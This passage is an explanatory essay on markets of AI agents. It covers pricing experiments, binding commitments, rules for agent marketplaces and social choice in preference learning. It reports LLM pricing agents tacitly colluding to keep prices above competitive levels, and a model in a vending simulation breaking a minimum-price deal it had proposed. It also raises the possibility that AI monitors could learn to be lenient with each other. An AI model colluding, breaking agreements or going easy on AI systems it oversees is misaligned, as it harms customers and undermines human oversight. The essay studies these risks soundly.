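Undercutting gains a firm about 7 units once, but if it starts a lasting price war, the firm loses 11 units in every later round. Two patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without making an agreement.

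The models did this. In the latest version of the experiment, from February 2026, GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average, 22 percent above the competitive price. Fish and colleagues found that the models' reasoning about price wars was part of the cause. When they returned to earlier points in the original GPT-4 runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model charged more. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

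Real sellers differ more than two copies of one model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
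| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Competition authorities could therefore limit how much price data rivals share and discourage a whole industry from using the same pricing system. The result for three sellers shows that adding one competitor may not be enough. Authorities also can't rely on inspecting the model and its instructions. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller, which should push prices close to cost. Prices stayed high when agents chose a price every round from the full price history, but moved towards the competitive level when agents updated a pricing plan every 25 rounds using summaries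 of their own profits.

The pricing experiments used small simulated markets without new competitors or suspicious customers. Their results matter beyond pricing because developers use some AI systems to monitor others. Two such systems might similarly learn to be lenient with each other without exchanging messages, although the experiments don't test this.

### Promises and threats that bind

Today's agents can make agreements but cannot bind themselves to keep them. In a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

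Future agents might make binding commitments by letting others read their code. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and cheats otherwise. An agent that submits a different program gets at most 1 instead of 3, because the other agent's program then cheats, so both cooperate even if they meet only once. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, credit this idea to Tennenholtz (2004). It is hard to apply to language models because nobody can reliably predict what a neural network will do from its parameters. A short program that holds both sides' money and releases it under fixed conditions would be easier to trust.

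The same ability to make binding commitments makes threats more dangerous. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide and would normally take 5 each. Before they bargain, each can bind itself to refuse anything below 8. If only one does, it gets 8 and the other accepts 2. If both do, they can't reach a deal and get nothing. When they choose simultaneously and use the same strategy, each makes the threat 60 percent of the time. The talks then fail in 36 percent of cases, and each agent gets 3.2 units on average instead of 5.

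If the agents can see each other's threats, the first to commit gets the 8 units. This rewards committing quickly, so an agent may commit before finding out what the other side wants or has already promised. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in a 2019 post. An agent can defend itself by publicly committing to accept an equal split and refuse anything worse, since threatening it then gains nothing. But this fails if the other agent commits before reading that rule, or if the two disagree about what split is fair.

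People could create a similar problem through the aims they give their agents. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal often gets a better one, so each user has a reason to choose a tougher agent than the other side's. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

### Rules for a market of agents

Human markets rely on legal names, courts and credit records. Hadfield and Koh ask what the equivalents for AI agents should be. One option is to register every contract-signing agent to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and someone who tells an agent to make a million dollars may foresee very little of what it does. The other option is to make the agent itself a legal person, much as Salib and Goldstein propose, with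 assets that a court could seize.

Records of past behaviour can keep agents honest, but only if an agent can't easily escape its record. Suppose cheating a customer earns an agent $50, while a clean record earns it $2 more on every later trade. An agent that expects another 100 trades would give up $200 in later earnings to gain $50. If its owner can restart it under a new name for $20, and customers trust new names, cheating becomes profitable again. Registration therefore has to make new identities expensive or hard to get. But if records are permanent, a single accident could shut a useful agent out of the market forever.

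Hadfield and Koh also suggest something like occupational licences for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. Governments could restrict some agents to approved platforms, where rules like the one about reading messages before paying would apply to everyone.

Experiments with agent marketplaces suggest what such rules should address. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search system worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. A platform could remove this advantage by collecting offers for a fixed period and showing them together.

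In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some employees' agents ran on a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair.

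The volunteers were a small group who all worked for the model's developer. Still, if people cannot tell that their agent is getting them poor deals, customer ratings won't reflect it. A platform would have to publish comparisons of the deals different agents get for similar goods.

### Whose preferences should agents follow?

Whoever instructs a shared agent or writes a platform's rules has to decide what counts as a good result, and people disagree. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank the ways an AI system could respond to risky medical questions:

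| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer plainly | Answer with a warning | Refuse |
| 2 | Answer with a warning | Refuse | Answer plainly |
| 3 | Refuse | Answer plainly | Answer with a warning |

Suppose two thirds of users prefer a plain answer to a warning, two thirds prefer a warning to a refusal, and two thirds prefer a refusal to a plain answer. Whichever response the system gives, two thirds of users would prefer a particular alternative. If users vote on two options and then on the winner against the third, the option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

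Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever voting rule can avoid all such problems. With three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must break at least one of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

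AI developers also combine preferences, often without choosing a voting rule. In a common form of training, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns one score per answer that best predicts their choices. The AI system then learns to give high-scoring answers to everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters disagree for reasons missing from the reward model's data, this scoring works like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

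For example, suppose 55 percent of raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, and 45 percent rank B first, C second and A third. Most raters prefer A to B, but A wins only 55 percent of its comparisons overall while B wins 72.5 percent, because everyone prefers B to C. Training therefore favours B, though it would have favoured A if the developer had left out C, which nobody ranked first. B may be the better compromise, but nobody decided that it was. In the medical example, all three responses would get the same score, which would hide the disagreement.

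Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If an answer is 1 unit better than the alternative for 60 percent of users and 10 units worse for the rest, it wins most comparisons, but choosing it leaves users 3.4 units worse off on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that standard training methods can produce a model that serves the average user far worse than the best available model would.

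*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should deliberately decide whose feedback to collect and in what form, and that they could combine the raters' judgements with an explicit voting rule before training. Arrow's theorem would still apply, but people could see which rule the developer chose and object to it.

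Another possibility is to give groups with different values different AI systems. This works well when an answer affects only the person who asked for it, but not when someone wants help building a weapon or when agents share a computing budget, because other people then bear some of the consequences.
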